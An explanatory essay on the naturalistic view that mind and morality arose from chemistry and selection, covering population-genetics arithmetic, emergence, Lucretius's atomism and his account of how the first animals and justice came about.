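# Mind and ethics as products of chance chemistry, competition and cooperation

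## What does it mean to say that mind and ethics emerged from chemistry?

The naturalistic account of mind and ethics is the view that thinking and moral feeling arose without a designer, a purpose or an immaterial soul. On this view, chance chemical events on the early Earth produced molecules that copied themselves. The copies competed and sometimes cooperated, and after a few billion years their descendants included animals that think, feel guilt and argue about fairness. The idea is much older than the science behind it, and the Roman poet Lucretius is its fullest ancient source. Its modern form starts with Charles Darwin, who explained in 1859 how useful traits can build up without design and in 1871 offered a similar explanation for the human moral sense.

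People tend to accept or reject this account whole, but it contains five separate claims:

1. Chance chemistry produced replicators: things, such as an RNA strand or a gene, whose copies carry their variations forward.
2. Selection followed, so that variants which left more copies became more common.
3. Selection produced cooperation (behaviour that benefits another at some cost to the one who acts) as well as competition.
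4. Selection produced minds.
5. Selection produced moral faculties, meaning the capacities for sympathy, guilt, fairness judgements and the following of norms.

Each of these claims could be true and the next one false. Molecules might copy themselves, with errors, without any version copying faster than the others, so there would be replicators but no selection. Selection might act on speed alone forever, with fast copiers crowding out slow ones and none helping another. Cooperation does not require a mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* distinguishes psychological altruism, which is caring about others for their own sake, from biological altruism, which only means raising another's reproductive success and involves no motives. Nor does selection particularly favour minds. Levine, in *how morality came into the world*, a short essay tracing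 the whole chain from matter to compassion, points out that insentient grasses are still more common than sentient mammals. He also finds it easy to imagine a powerful and intelligent being that does not care about anyone, which would be a case of claim 4 without claim 5.

The later claims don't all depend on the earlier ones, either. Minds might have come from hunting and hiding, with cooperation playing little part, so claim 4 could be true even if claim 3 is false. Still, believing the whole account means believing all five claims, which is a stronger commitment than it feels like. Someone who gives each claim a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all five together about a 59% chance.

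### How selection works

Selection needs three conditions. Members of a population differ (variation), offspring tend to resemble their parents in those differences (inheritance), and some variants leave more offspring than others (differences in reproduction). In *The Units of Selection*, the geneticist Lewontin (1970) drew three such principles from Darwin's argument and noted how little they assume. They do not mention genes or require scarcity. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, the strain that divides faster will still come to outnumber the other.

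A small reproductive advantage can make a rare variant common because it compounds over generations. If 50 of 1,000 bacteria carry a variant that leaves 101 offspring for every 100 that the ordinary type leaves, and the total stays at 1,000, the expected number of carriers after one generation is about 50.5. The lecture notes for ICTS's *Population Genetics Course* derive the rule that each generation multiplies the ratio q/p by 1 + s, where q is the share of the favoured type, p is the share of the ordinary type and s is the advantage, here 0.01. After t generations, the ratio has grown by a factor of (1 + s)^t. It starts at 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. The favoured type makes up 12.5% of the population after 100 generations and 28% after 200, then passes half around generation 296 and reaches 95% at about generation 592. Reaching 95% would take twelve days for bacteria that divide every half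 hour, and nearly 15,000 years for humans, at 25 years a generation.

The University of British Columbia's *Models of Selection* sets students this same problem for three strengths of selection, with a variant spreading from 5% to 95% of the population. This takes about 62 generations with an advantage of 10% and about 5,900 with an advantage of 0.1%, so an advantage a hundred times weaker takes roughly a hundred times as long to produce the same change.

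This arithmetic leaves out luck, which matters a great deal when a variant is new, because the first carrier of an improvement may starve before it reproduces. By the formula in Barton (2016), a single new copy with advantage s has roughly a 2s chance of taking over a large population. For a 1% advantage that is about 2%, so about forty-nine in fifty such improvements disappear, but selection still gets results because useful variants arise repeatedly.

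The three conditions are also somewhat imprecise. Lewontin's original wording required reproductive success itself to be heritable. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, shows that this is too strict. If tall individuals have more offspring and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller even if height no longer affects how many offspring anyone has. He also describes a population in which every individual splits in two, but type A does so sooner than type B. If A splits daily and B every second day, then after ten days one A has 1,024 descendants and one B has 32, although every parent had exactly two offspring. "Differences in reproduction" therefore has to cover speed as well as number. The conditions can also hold without producing change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* describes a population where each variant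 does better when it is rare. Such a population can settle into a stable mixture and stop changing while selection continues. Biologists have exact models for many of these cases, so they are problems for the three-line definition and not for the theory.

These conditions are so general that they can hold where nothing is alive. Lewontin describes experiments by the biologist Sol Spiegelman and colleagues, who mixed the chemical building blocks of RNA with an enzyme that copies RNA and added a single strand as a template. Copying errors produced mutant strands. When the experimenters added a substance that interferes with copying, the original strand took 4.1 minutes to double and one resistant mutant took 2.0. At those rates, and while the ingredients last, one original strand would become about a thousand in 41 minutes, and one resistant strand would become well over a million. This is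 good evidence for claim 2 at the level of molecules, but it doesn't support claim 1, because the copying enzyme came from a virus, which is already a product of evolution.

### What "random" describes

The word "chance" is used in at least three senses, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Darwinism. It can mean that a theory deals in probabilities, that an event happens without regard to its usefulness, or that nobody designed it. Biologists who call mutations random usually mean the second. A mutation that thickens fur is no more likely to occur because the animal is cold. The earlier naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, by contrast, thought that variations arise as fitting responses to what the environment demands. A common objection to the whole account, that an eye or a brain is too intricate to have come about by chance, slightly misstates the theory, mostly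 because the word is ambiguous.

In a cold place, though, whether the thick fur then spreads is not random. Dice can illustrate the difference. If a player throws a hundred dice together, the odds against a hundred sixes are more than 10^77 to one. But if the player keeps every six and rethrows only the others, about 99 of the dice will show a six after 25 rounds, even though every throw is fair. The player wants sixes, whereas selection has no target, and variants last if they happen to work at the time. Darwin explained the eye in this way, as starting from a patch of light-sensitive tissue and developing through a long series of slight changes, each an improvement.

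This account needs two qualifications. First, a variant can spread through a finite population because its carriers were lucky, which biologists call drift. The geneticist Motoo Kimura argued that most evolutionary change at the level of DNA happens this way. But drift does not favour better variants over worse ones, so it is a poor explanation for an organ like the eye. Second, the definition of selection does not require variation to be random. Godfrey-Smith allows that selection could act on variations that already tended to be useful, though it would then explain less of the result.

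### Weak and strong emergence

To say that mind "emerged" from chemistry is partly to say that chemistry came first and minds came later. It is also a claim about minds today, which depend on brains whose molecules do not think. In this second sense, a property is emergent when a whole has it but none of its parts do. On its own, this definition is very broad, and Chalmers (2002) notes in *Varieties of Emergence* that filing cabinets and decks of cards would qualify. The philosopher Mark Bedau calls this broad kind "nominal" emergence and distinguishes it from two more interesting kinds, weak and strong.

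A property is weakly emergent if it is surprising, given the parts and their rules, but someone with enough patience could in principle derive it from them. The standard example is the Game of Life, a grid of squares that are each on or off. At every tick, a square that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a square that is off turns on if exactly three are. All other squares turn off or stay off. None of these rules involves movement, but one pattern of five squares, the glider, reappears after four ticks in the same shape, one square further along the diagonal. This is hard to guess from the rules, but anyone can work it out with a pencil and predict that an undisturbed glider will have moved 100 squares after 400 ticks.

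A property is strongly emergent if it could not be deduced, even in principle, from lower-level facts. Chalmers thinks there is exactly one clear case, conscious experience, meaning that there is something it is like to be a creature. He gives two reasons. A colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about brains apparently still could not deduce what seeing red is like. He also sees no contradiction in a world physically identical to this one in which nobody experiences anything. If he is right, nature contains extra basic laws that tie brain states to experiences, and physics as it stands is incomplete.

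The history of the idea is a reason for caution. In 1925 the British philosopher C. D. Broad argued that some wholes have properties that nobody could deduce, even in theory, from complete knowledge of the parts in other settings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, this outlook began to lose popularity soon afterwards, as quantum chemistry and then molecular biochemistry gradually broke down the boundaries between levels. We may also come to explain consciousness in terms of its parts, and some physicalists (who hold that physical facts fix all the others) already argue that certain puzzling features of experience are illusions. But consciousness may be an exception. Past successes explained how things are built and how they behave, and Chalmers objects that such an explanation would leave out the feeling.

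The first three claims need only weak emergence, but the difference between weak and strong emergence matters for claim 4. Selection can plausibly explain why there are brains that tell ripe fruit from unripe, but if experience is strongly emergent, a further law would have to explain why telling them apart feels like anything. The account would still be naturalistic, with no designer or soul, but it would include more than chemistry and selection.

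### Explaining morality and justifying it

"Where does morality come from?" can mean at least three things: why people have moral faculties at all, why they hold the particular moral beliefs they do, and whether those beliefs are justified. The belief that people owe more to their own family than to strangers raises all three questions. The ability to think in terms of owing is part of humans' moral faculties. Humans may favour family so often partly because of an evolved tendency to favour kin, which other animals share. Whether people really do owe their family more is a normative question, about what they ought to do, and answering the first two questions doesn't settle it.

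Even the two explanatory questions can have different answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that selection might have directly produced the capacity for moral judgement, while people reach some of their moral conclusions by reasoning, much as they do in physics. Alternatively, the capacity could be a by-product of general intelligence, while evolved emotional dispositions still influence the judgements people make. Claim 5 is ambiguous on this point, since "selection produced moral faculties" could describe either case.

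The confusion persists because people use "morality" for two different things. Biologists who ask how morality evolved mean what people observably feel, judge and do, while philosophers who ask what morality requires mean what people ought to do. In 1975 the biologist E. O. Wilson proposed that biologists temporarily take over ethics from philosophers. This makes sense for the observable facts but is much harder to make sense of for the "ought". Anyone who argues from biological facts to a moral justification has to add a philosophical premise and defend it.

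### The rival accounts

Believers in design reject the first claims in the chain, or at least deny that they are enough. William Paley, an English clergyman, wrote that one fine adaptation "was not the gift of chance". The botanist Asa Gray agreed with Darwin about selection but wanted him to assume that something had led variation "along certain beneficial lines". On that view, evolution is a way of carrying out a design.

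Dualists can accept the whole biological account of bodies. They reject claim 4 because they hold that the mind is a non-physical substance. René Descartes thought this substance was separate from the body, while in some recent versions of dualism it arises from a sufficiently complex brain and continues to depend on it.

Panpsychists also object to claim 4, but for nearly the opposite reason. They think that all matter has some very simple form of experience, and that evolution arranged this experience into minds rather than creating it from matter that had none.

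Non-natural moral realists can grant all five claims. They hold that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or feels, and that these truths are not facts of the kind the natural sciences study. But if pointless suffering really is bad, and people can see that it is, they may believe it partly because they have seen it. A history of moral belief that mentions only selection and culture would then leave out a cause.

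## How did Lucretius explain life and mind without a designer?

In *On the Nature of Things*, a Latin poem in six books, Lucretius tried to explain everything from thunder to falling in love by the movements of particles too small to see. He wrote it in the first century BCE to spread the philosophy of Epicurus, who had founded his school in Athens about 250 years earlier. Epicurus thought that fear of the gods and fear of death ruin people's lives, and that understanding nature would cure both. According to Trépanier's *Lucretius*, the poem reproduces Epicurus's doctrine faithfully and is the fullest surviving source for his physics, so most of its ideas are probably older than Lucretius.

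The Epicureans believed in gods, but they thought that perfectly happy beings would have no reason to make a world or run one. Lucretius adds that gods who had never seen a human being would not have known what to make. He also thinks the world suits people too badly to have been built for them. He says that heat and cold make two thirds of it useless, bad weather ruins the crops, and human babies are helpless while young animals manage without nurses or rattles. This last argument counts only against a designer who cared about human comfort. Even if these arguments work, they don't explain where animals and minds came from, so Lucretius needed his own account.

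### Atoms, void and the swerve

Lucretius starts with atoms and void, or empty space. Atoms are solid, and nothing can cut or destroy them. They have size, shape and weight but no colour, warmth or smell, which belong only to the things they make up. There are a limited number of shapes but infinitely many atoms of each shape, and they never stop moving. He compares them to specks of dust in a sunbeam, which jostle as if in battle.

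In Lucretius's account, atoms left alone fall downward. He argues that heavy things fall faster than light ones through air or water only because air and water slow the light ones more, so in empty space all atoms must fall at the same speed. If they all fell straight down, like drops of rain, they would never collide and nothing would form. He therefore supposes that now and then, at no fixed time or place, an atom shifts sideways by the smallest possible amount. This is the swerve, or *clinamen* in Latin. Trépanier likens it to changing lanes on a highway rather than taking an exit.

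A shift that small could only make an atom hit one right beside it, since both keep falling at the same speed. But with infinitely many atoms, some will have neighbours that close, and one collision is enough to start others because the atoms rebound in new directions. A bigger weakness is that Lucretius may not have needed the swerve to explain how collisions began. He believed that atoms had always existed and that they moved in past ages as they do now. If they had always been colliding, there was no first collision to explain.

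Lucretius also uses the swerve to explain how voluntary action is possible. If every movement follows from an earlier one in a fixed order, he asks, how can living things go where they want? He points out that racehorses take a moment to burst out when the gates open, which he explains by saying that the movement starts in the mind and has to spread through the body. He adds that when a strong force shoves people forward, they can feel something in their chests resisting it. These examples show that acting voluntarily differs from being pushed, but not that voluntary actions are free of earlier causes, since the horse's eagerness to run could itself come from its training.

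Even if decisions did begin with a swerve, randomness seems a poor basis for freedom. If an atom in a woman's mind swerves for no reason and her arm goes up, she has no more control over it than if somebody had lifted it for her. Scholars disagree about whether the theory was this crude. Trépanier describes one reading on which every voluntary action involves a swerve, and a more modest one on which swerves only loosen the chain of causes enough for a mind to develop some independence over time. The modest reading avoids the problem of the arm but doesn't explain how the independence develops. Epicurus's own surviving works are little help, because they never mention the swerve. He apparently did not rely on it even in the long passages where he defends human agency.

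The swerve is also random in a stronger sense than evolutionary biology requires, because it has no cause. A random mutation can have an ordinary cause, such as radiation. Lucretius's explanation of life could therefore work without swerves, as long as atoms still collided in enough different ways.

### Feeling from parts that do not feel

If atoms have only size, shape and weight, creatures that feel must consist of parts that don't. Lucretius thinks there is plenty of evidence for this. Cattle turn grass into living flesh, people do the same with beef, and eggs become chicks. He also believes worms come from rotting mud, which is false, but the other examples don't depend on it.

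Lucretius agrees with the obvious objection that a mixture of stones, wood and earth feels nothing, however thoroughly it is mixed. He answers that only some atoms can produce feeling, and that they need the right arrangement and movements. He compares atoms to letters, since the same letters make up the words for sky, sea and sun, and changing their order changes the word.

He then argues against the alternative, that the atoms themselves feel. An atom would have to feel either as a part of a body does or as a whole animal does. But parts don't feel on their own; a severed hand, for example, feels nothing. An atom that felt as a whole animal does would be a living thing and so would die, but atoms are supposed to last forever. Also, many tiny animals packed together would be a crowd, not a bigger animal. If atoms instead lose their own feelings when they join a body and take on the body's,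 Lucretius sees no point in supposing they had any before.

Lucretius also notes that a blow can knock someone unconscious without destroying any atoms, and that the person may recover. Feeling therefore seems to depend on the atoms' positions and movements, which the blow disturbed. He thinks pleasure and pain are movements of atoms too, so a single atom can't feel either, because it has no smaller atoms moving inside it.

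In the best-known part of the argument, Lucretius jokes that if a feeling animal needs feeling atoms, then a laughing man needs laughing atoms. These atoms would shake with laughter, wet their cheeks with tears, and hold learned discussions about what they were made of. Atoms that philosophised would in turn need smaller philosophising atoms inside them, and so on without end. Since this is absurd, a man can laugh without laughing atoms, and Lucretius sees no reason why a man can't also feel without feeling atoms.

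Lucretius's joke about laughing atoms refutes the general rule that a whole can only have properties that its parts also have, but it's less convincing about feeling. The laughter other people observe is a movement of the face and chest, and it's easy to see how small movements add up to a large one. It's much harder to see how they add up to being amused, which is why Chalmers treats conscious experience as an exception among emergent properties. Panpsychists can ignore the joke because they attribute only very simple experience to matter, but they still have to explain why many simple experiences would form one mind instead of remaining separate.

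### A mind in the chest

For Lucretius the mind is a part of the body, as a hand or a foot is. He distinguishes the *animus*, which thinks and feels joy and fear, from the *anima*, a soul that runs through the rest of the body and obeys the *animus*. He places the *animus* in the chest because that is where people feel fear throbbing. Greek doctors had already discovered the nerves, which settled the question in favour of the head, but Trépanier notes that Lucretius did not try to update Epicurus's science.

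Lucretius argues that the mind is physical because it moves the limbs, nothing can move a body without touching it, and only bodies can touch. A dualist will deny that movement requires touch, and gravity suggests that contact is less essential than Lucretius thought. His observations are harder to dismiss. A wound can make someone faint, and judgement is weak in childhood, grows stronger with the body and fails with it in old age. Lucretius uses facts like these in about thirty arguments that the soul dies with the body. These facts are good evidence that minds depend on bodies, which some dualists accept, but they don't establish what a mind consists of.

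Lucretius held that the mind consists of very small, smooth, round atoms. He reasoned that thought is so quick because small, round things move easily, as water flows more easily than honey and a light breath scatters poppy seeds but not a pile of stones. He also argued that since a corpse looks and weighs the same as the living body did, whatever has left it must be extremely fine, like the bouquet that wine can lose without shrinking.

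These atoms form four substances: breath, heat, air and a fourth that has no name. Lucretius adds the fourth because he doesn't think the other three could produce the movements that cause sensation. It is the finest and most mobile of the four, so it moves first. It sets the heat moving, then the breath and the air, and the movement passes through the blood and flesh to the bones and marrow.

Lucretius does at least use the three named substances to explain temperament. He says lions have more heat and are quick to anger, deer have more cold breath and are timid, and cattle have more calm air. People differ in the same way, although he thinks reason can overcome most of the effect. This theory is wrong, but it could be tested by checking whether fierce animals are hotter than timid ones.

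The nameless substance is much less useful. Its fineness might explain why sensations spread quickly through the body, but not why sensations exist. Lucretius argues in Book 2 that atoms can't feel, so the feeling must come from how this substance's atoms are arranged and how they move. He could say that only these atoms can form the necessary arrangements, but he never describes those arrangements or says how to detect them. Scientists sometimes propose a substance before anyone has detected it, which can be reasonable if the proposal predicts something new, but this proposal mostly gives the problem a new name.

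### The first animals

In Book 5, Lucretius says the young earth produced plants first and then animals. In his account, birds hatched from eggs, while land animals, including humans, grew in wombs rooted in the soil and fed on a milky juice from the ground. His evidence is that small creatures still seem to come out of the earth after rain, so a younger earth might have produced larger ones. He thinks the earth stopped producing them as it aged, just as a woman stops bearing children. The evidence is mistaken, since those small creatures have parents, and comparing the earth to a mother doesn't explain how soil could make an animal.

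Lucretius thought that many of the first creatures the earth produced were malformed. Some lacked feet or hands, some had no mouth or eyes, and some had limbs stuck so fast to their bodies that they couldn't escape danger or reach food. They died without offspring. For a kind of animal to continue, he says, it needs food, a way for seed to leave the body, and males and females whose bodies fit together.

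Other kinds died out although nothing was wrong with their bodies. Every kind that still exists has had something to protect it from the beginning: lions have their strength, foxes their cunning and deer their speed. Dogs, sheep and cattle lasted because they were useful to people, who fed and guarded them in return. Animals with none of these advantages became prey until none were left. A monster without a mouth would starve anywhere, but a slow, harmless animal might do well on an island with no lions. Whether a species survives thus depends partly on what lives around it, as modern biologists also think.

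Lucretius rules out centaurs and other mythical hybrids, even for the early earth. A horse is in its prime at three, when a child still wants its mother's breast, so the two halves of a centaur would not have matured together. Diets differ too, since goats grow fat on hemlock, which poisons people. Chance could produce many things in his world, but fixed rules limited which parts could go together.

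In Book 4 he applies the same approach to organs. He argues that sight is an effect of having eyes, not the reason they exist, because there was no seeing before there were eyes. Tongues came long before speech, and ears before anyone heard a sound. Tools are different, he says, because their inventors already had a use in mind. People fought before they had shields, slept before they had beds and were thirsty before they had cups.

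This is right about foresight, but it leaves out half of the modern explanation. In Darwin's account of the eye, seeing didn't cause the first light-sensitive patch, but it helped the animals that had one, which partly explains why later animals have better eyes. Lucretius doesn't consider this, so in his account a complete eye has to appear at once. That is like having to roll a hundred sixes in a single throw, instead of keeping the sixes and rethrowing the other dice.

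Lucretius could account for something as unlikely as life arising by chance because he believed that atoms, space and time are all infinite. Atoms will therefore eventually form every possible combination, just as a hundred sixes in a row will turn up if a die is thrown infinitely many times, and there must be other worlds with their own people and animals. But this argument would work equally well for almost any animal that could stay alive, so it explains very little about the ones that exist.

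### Empedocles and Aristotle's objection

Lucretius owed much of this to Empedocles, a Greek philosopher and poet of the fifth century BCE. Empedocles held that everything consists of earth, air, fire and water, which Love brings together and Strife separates. *A theory of natural selection, 5th century BC* (2019) quotes fragments in which he describes faces without necks, arms without shoulders and eyes without foreheads, all wandering alone. Love then joined these parts at random, and the results included cattle with human faces. This is part of a repeating cycle in which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, animals arise twice, once while Strife is gaining and once while Love is.

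Lucretius kept Empedocles's idea that nature had no plan and that many early creatures failed. He dropped Love and Strife and, as Trépanier points out, rejected even temporary mixtures of species. This made the theory less fanciful, but it left him with no source of new kinds once the earth had stopped producing them, whereas Empedocles's loose body parts could combine in new ways.

About three centuries before Lucretius wrote, Aristotle clearly stated Empedocles's idea in his *Physics* in order to reject it. He used the example of teeth, which are sharp in front for tearing and broad at the back for grinding. On Empedocles's view, teeth might grow this way by necessity and be useful only by coincidence. Animals whose parts happened to suit them would have survived, and the others would have perished, like Empedocles's human-faced cattle.

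Aristotle objects that teeth always, or nearly always, grow this way, and coincidences aren't so regular. Nobody thinks frequent rain in winter is a coincidence, though they might if it often rained at the height of summer. If things happen either by coincidence or for a purpose, and the growth of teeth is no coincidence, then teeth must grow for a purpose.

An atomist can reply that this confuses why the first animal with such teeth had them with why its descendants have them too. The teeth could have first appeared by coincidence even if their recurrence isn't one. Lucretius believed that each kind of thing grows from its own kind of seed by a fixed law of nature, so once sharp front teeth existed, they would keep appearing without anything aiming at them. Winter rain also seems to be regular without having a purpose, although some scholars think Aristotle believed it had one.

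This reply defeats the objection as an argument for purpose, but it depends on inheritance. The atomists couldn't explain well how a seed could contain the plan of a tooth, or why the plan almost always worked. Aristotle was right that this regularity needed explaining.

### What is missing by Darwin's standard

Selection needs variation, inheritance and differences in reproduction, and Lucretius noticed all three. He points out that no two animals of the same species look exactly alike, which is how a cow searching for her lost calf can ignore the others. He knew that children can resemble their grandparents, and suggested that parents pass on atoms from their ancestors. In his account, monsters and extinct species failed to reproduce while others succeeded.

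However, he never connects these observations. He mentions the calves only to make it plausible that atoms also differ in shape. He doesn't ask whether a slightly faster deer might leave more fawns than a slower one, or whether this would make deer faster over many generations. Holmes (2005), in *Lucretius on Creation and Evolution*, a review of Gordon Campbell's commentary on part of Book 5, notes that species in the poem are fixed and that Lucretius has nothing like mutation.

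His version of selection can therefore only remove kinds of animal. Suppose the earth produces 1,000 kinds and 900 die out. The remaining 100 may be better at surviving than the average of the original 1,000, but none is better than the best of them. In Darwin's theory, the survivors' offspring vary again, so some can be better than any animal before them, and small improvements can build up over many generations. Darwin's theory also links species through shared ancestors, whereas Lucretius has them coming out of the ground separately. A bat's wing and a human arm contain matching bones, which makes sense if bats and humans share an ancestor and is hard to explain otherwise.

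Humans are a partial exception. In Lucretius's history of early people, living with fire, huts and families made their bodies less able to stand the cold and their tempers gentler, and they then made their first pacts. According to Holmes's account of the commentary, Campbell thinks people passed these changes on to their descendants, which would make humans the only species in the poem to evolve. But they would have evolved by inheriting traits their parents acquired during life, an idea usually associated with Lamarck, rather than by selection among variants.

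Holmes is wary of using modern science to show that Lucretius was right. She argues that how he reached his conclusions matters even when they match modern ones. Campbell, for example, connects Lucretius's fixed species with the recent idea that species often stay much the same for long periods. The resemblance is slight, because biologists who hold this idea think that species can change but often don't, whereas Lucretius thought that a law of nature kept them from changing.

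### The poem after 1417

Lucretius's poem survived the Middle Ages in two ninth-century manuscripts and returned to general circulation after Poggio Bracciolini, a papal secretary, rediscovered it in 1417. According to Trépanier, the Church distrusted the poem's ideas but kept it off the Index of banned books as long as it stayed among the learned. The authorities did ban early translations into everyday languages. Denys Lambin, who edited the poem in 1563, called Lucretius the sweetest of the Roman poets and supplied the accepted Aristotelian answer wherever Lucretius departed from it. In the seventeenth century, Pierre Gassendi built a Christian version of atomism from Lucretius and an ancient biography of Epicurus. Holmes counts the poem among the most prominent explanations of life that did not appeal to purpose from the early Renaissance until 1859.

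David Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*, published in 1779, provides direct evidence that he used Lucretius's poem. The sceptic Philo quotes the lines in which Lucretius asks who could rule the boundless universe. Philo later revives what he calls the old Epicurean hypothesis, though with a finite amount of matter instead of an infinite one. On this hypothesis, matter passes through one arrangement after another until it reaches one that lasts. Philo suggests that the parts of animals fit together so well because an animal whose parts didn't fit would have died. This is very close to what Lucretius says about the monsters in Book 5, which is probably where Hume found the argument. But Hume doesn't cite that passage, and he could have learned the general idea from other ancient writers.

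The evidence that Lucretius influenced Erasmus Darwin, a physician and the grandfather of Charles, is weaker. His *Zoonomia* (1794) cites Hume for the idea that the world might have grown rather than been made, so there is at least a documented link to Lucretius through Hume. His long poem *The Temple of Nature* (1803), which follows life from its beginnings in the sea to human society, may well have been modeled on Lucretius. But he also proposed that all warm-blooded animals had developed from one simple ancestor, improving over millions of years, an idea he can't have found in Lucretius.

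Charles Darwin added a note to a later edition of *On the Origin of Species* in which he quoted Aristotle's passage about teeth and saw it as foreshadowing the principle of natural selection. He seems not to have realised that Aristotle rejected the view he was describing.

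## How did Lucretius and the Epicureans explain justice?

After describing the first animals in Book 5 of his poem, Lucretius explains human society, also without gods or a plan. In his account, nobody was just or unjust at first. People invented justice by agreeing neither to harm one another nor to be harmed, because such pacts were useful. Aristotle and the Stoics, a rival school, thought instead that humans are social by nature.

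Epicurus's own history of society has not survived, but Robitzsch (2024), in *The Origin of Justice*, thinks Lucretius probably followed it closely. Evidence also comes from short sayings on justice in Epicurus's *Principal Doctrines* and from an account by Hermarchus, who succeeded Epicurus as head of the school. The later philosopher Porphyry preserved Hermarchus's account in shortened form. Asmis (2024), in *The Social Contract in Epicureanism*, thinks it risky to treat Lucretius as a source for Epicurus, but she finds enough agreement between Lucretius and Hermarchus to suggest that both drew on Epicurus's basic view.

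### From solitary people to neighbours

Lucretius's first humans had strong bones and could stand heat, cold and disease. They hunted, gathered acorns and berries, and had no ploughs, clothes or fixed homes. Each kept whatever luck provided. Men and women met only briefly, when both wanted to, when the man used force, or when he offered food. They had no customs or laws, and Lucretius says they could not look to the common good. Robitzsch takes this to mean that they lacked the idea that something could be good for a group. They must still have known what was good for themselves, Robitzsch argues, since Epicureans thought every animal seeks pleasure from birth.

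Lucretius counts losses as well as gains throughout his history. In his account, wild animals ate early humans alive, and nobody came to help. But battles did not kill thousands of men in a single day, and people poisoned themselves by accident, whereas in his own time they poisoned each other on purpose.

In Lucretius's story, the first humans came out of the earth and could apparently look after themselves, but he doesn't say who looked after their children when there were no families. Robitzsch replies that the account would still be coherent if it began with families. That change would preserve the explanation of pacts, but the Epicureans would have to give up their claim that humans once needed nobody else.

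People then acquired huts, skins and fire, and men and women began living together with their children. This made them softer. Fire left them less able to bear the cold, sex sapped their strength, and children's charm broke down their parents' proud tempers. Lucretius doesn't explain what started the change. Robitzsch suggests that it came from many small improvements, each minor on its own, that gradually became habits.

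Neighbours now wanted to form ties, neither harming nor being harmed. They asked one another to protect their women and children. Since they could barely speak, they used cries and gestures to indicate that it was fair for everyone to pity the weak. Some people broke these pacts, but most kept them. Lucretius argues that the human race would otherwise have died out.

Lucretius had argued in the same way that every surviving kind of animal had something to protect it, and humans were protected by keeping their word. The argument only works if people needed pacts to survive, but they had previously managed without any. The softening partly explains the difference, but the new danger is less clear. Campbell, the commentator on Book 5, finds the threat of extinction surprising because the earlier stage was not very violent, and he explains it in terms from modern theories of strategy. Robitzsch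 thinks the danger came mostly from wild animals, so people who didn't help to fend them off put everyone at risk. Hermarchus also describes early humans banding together against animals, which supports this reading, although the pact in Lucretius is about neighbours not harming each other.

On either reading, the survival of the human race doesn't explain why any particular person kept a pact. A man who hid while his neighbours fought off a lion would have been at least as safe as they were.

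### Pity for the weak

Lucretius mentions pity for the weak in the same sentence as a pact for mutual safety. This is surprising because a baby, unlike a grown man, has nothing to offer in such a pact.

Robitzsch denies that this pity is a separate motive. On his reading, people agree in the pact that treating the weak kindly is right, and they agree because it benefits them. A community that protects its weak members may be more stable, and anyone might one day be injured and need the same protection. This reading fits other ancient reports that Epicureans thought even love for one's own children is not natural.

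Holmes, whose review of Campbell's commentary warned against reading modern science into Lucretius, starts instead with the helplessness of infants. Earlier in Book 5, Lucretius compares a newborn to a shipwrecked sailor, naked on the ground and in need of every kind of help. The young earth had once fed and warmed such infants, and when it stopped, someone else had to do so. For Holmes, the crucial moment comes when men realise that the children they live with are their own. The men begin to care for the children and are softened by them. Seeing the children's helplessness also makes the men aware of their own vulnerability, so they look for allies. Holmes distinguishes the pacts between men from their pity for women and children, who in Lucretius's account can't offer protection in return.

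Children matter more in Holmes's reading than in Robitzsch's, where they mainly give the adults more to protect. The problem is that Lucretius never says fathers saw their own weakness in their children. Holmes infers this partly from parallels within the poem. For example, Lucretius uses the same verb for entrusting children to neighbours as for entrusting sheep and cattle to human care. A line is also missing from the text just where Lucretius says what people learned from living together, so nobody can be sure what he said they learned.

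But Robitzsch's reading doesn't easily explain the line about children's charm, in which parents change because of their feelings rather than their reasoning. In *The Genealogy of Justice and Laws in Epicureanism*, Aoiz and Boeri treat usefulness and friendship as joint causes of the first pacts. They argue that the sharp contrast between selfishness and altruism distorts how ancient people thought about relationships. The Latin word for what the neighbours formed, *amicitia*, can mean either a friendship or an alliance, so the word alone doesn't settle the question.

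### Kings, gold and law

In Lucretius's account, the pacts were later disturbed as cleverer people showed the others new ways of living and kings began to found cities. The kings built citadels as refuges for themselves, and gave out cattle and land according to each person's beauty, strength and intelligence. The discovery of gold then took honour away from the strong and the beautiful, because most people, however handsome or brave, follow whoever is rich.

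The next stage was worse, as people killed their kings and, as Lucretius puts it, trampled on the crowns they had once feared. Everyone then tried to gain power for himself. Eventually some people taught the rest to appoint magistrates and live under laws. The others accepted this willingly because they were tired of feuds, in which angry people took harsher revenge than just laws now allow.

Lucretius says the laws also did harm, because fear of punishment has spoiled the good things in life ever since. Robitzsch notes that the poem discusses religion immediately afterwards, and that in Hermarchus's account lawgivers added religious threats to their penalties. Since Epicurus wanted above all to free people from fear, an Epicurean could only see law as both good and bad. Throughout Lucretius's history, each solution creates a new problem. Fire kept people warm but made them feel the cold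 more, and cities kept kings safe but became something for everyone else to fight over.

Hermarchus explains laws more simply, by saying that people forget what is useful. As Asmis reports, he thought that humans first agreed not to kill one another but had only a vague sense of why this was useful, and often forgot it. A few people who remembered explained it to some of the others and frightened the rest with penalties. If everyone could see and remember what was useful, he says, nobody would need laws. He also says that the people who were to live under the lasting laws agreed to them, so no one imposed them by force. Those whom the penalties frightened can still have agreed to them, because someone can accept in advance a penalty that will frighten him later. For example, a man who wants to stop gambling might promise to pay his brother a large sum if he gambles again.

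None of this required anyone to foresee the result. Epicurus wrote in a letter that events first teach people and force changes on them, and that reasoning later refines what they have learned. His example was language, which began as sounds people made because of what they felt and only later acquired agreed meanings. Robitzsch applies this pattern to justice, arguing that circumstances led neighbours to make pacts and reasoning later turned the pacts into laws. Asmis accepts the pattern but points out that making a pact already takes some reasoning. Lucretius describes people who can understand an offer and remember a promise, so his history explains the origin of rules more than the origin of the abilities they require.

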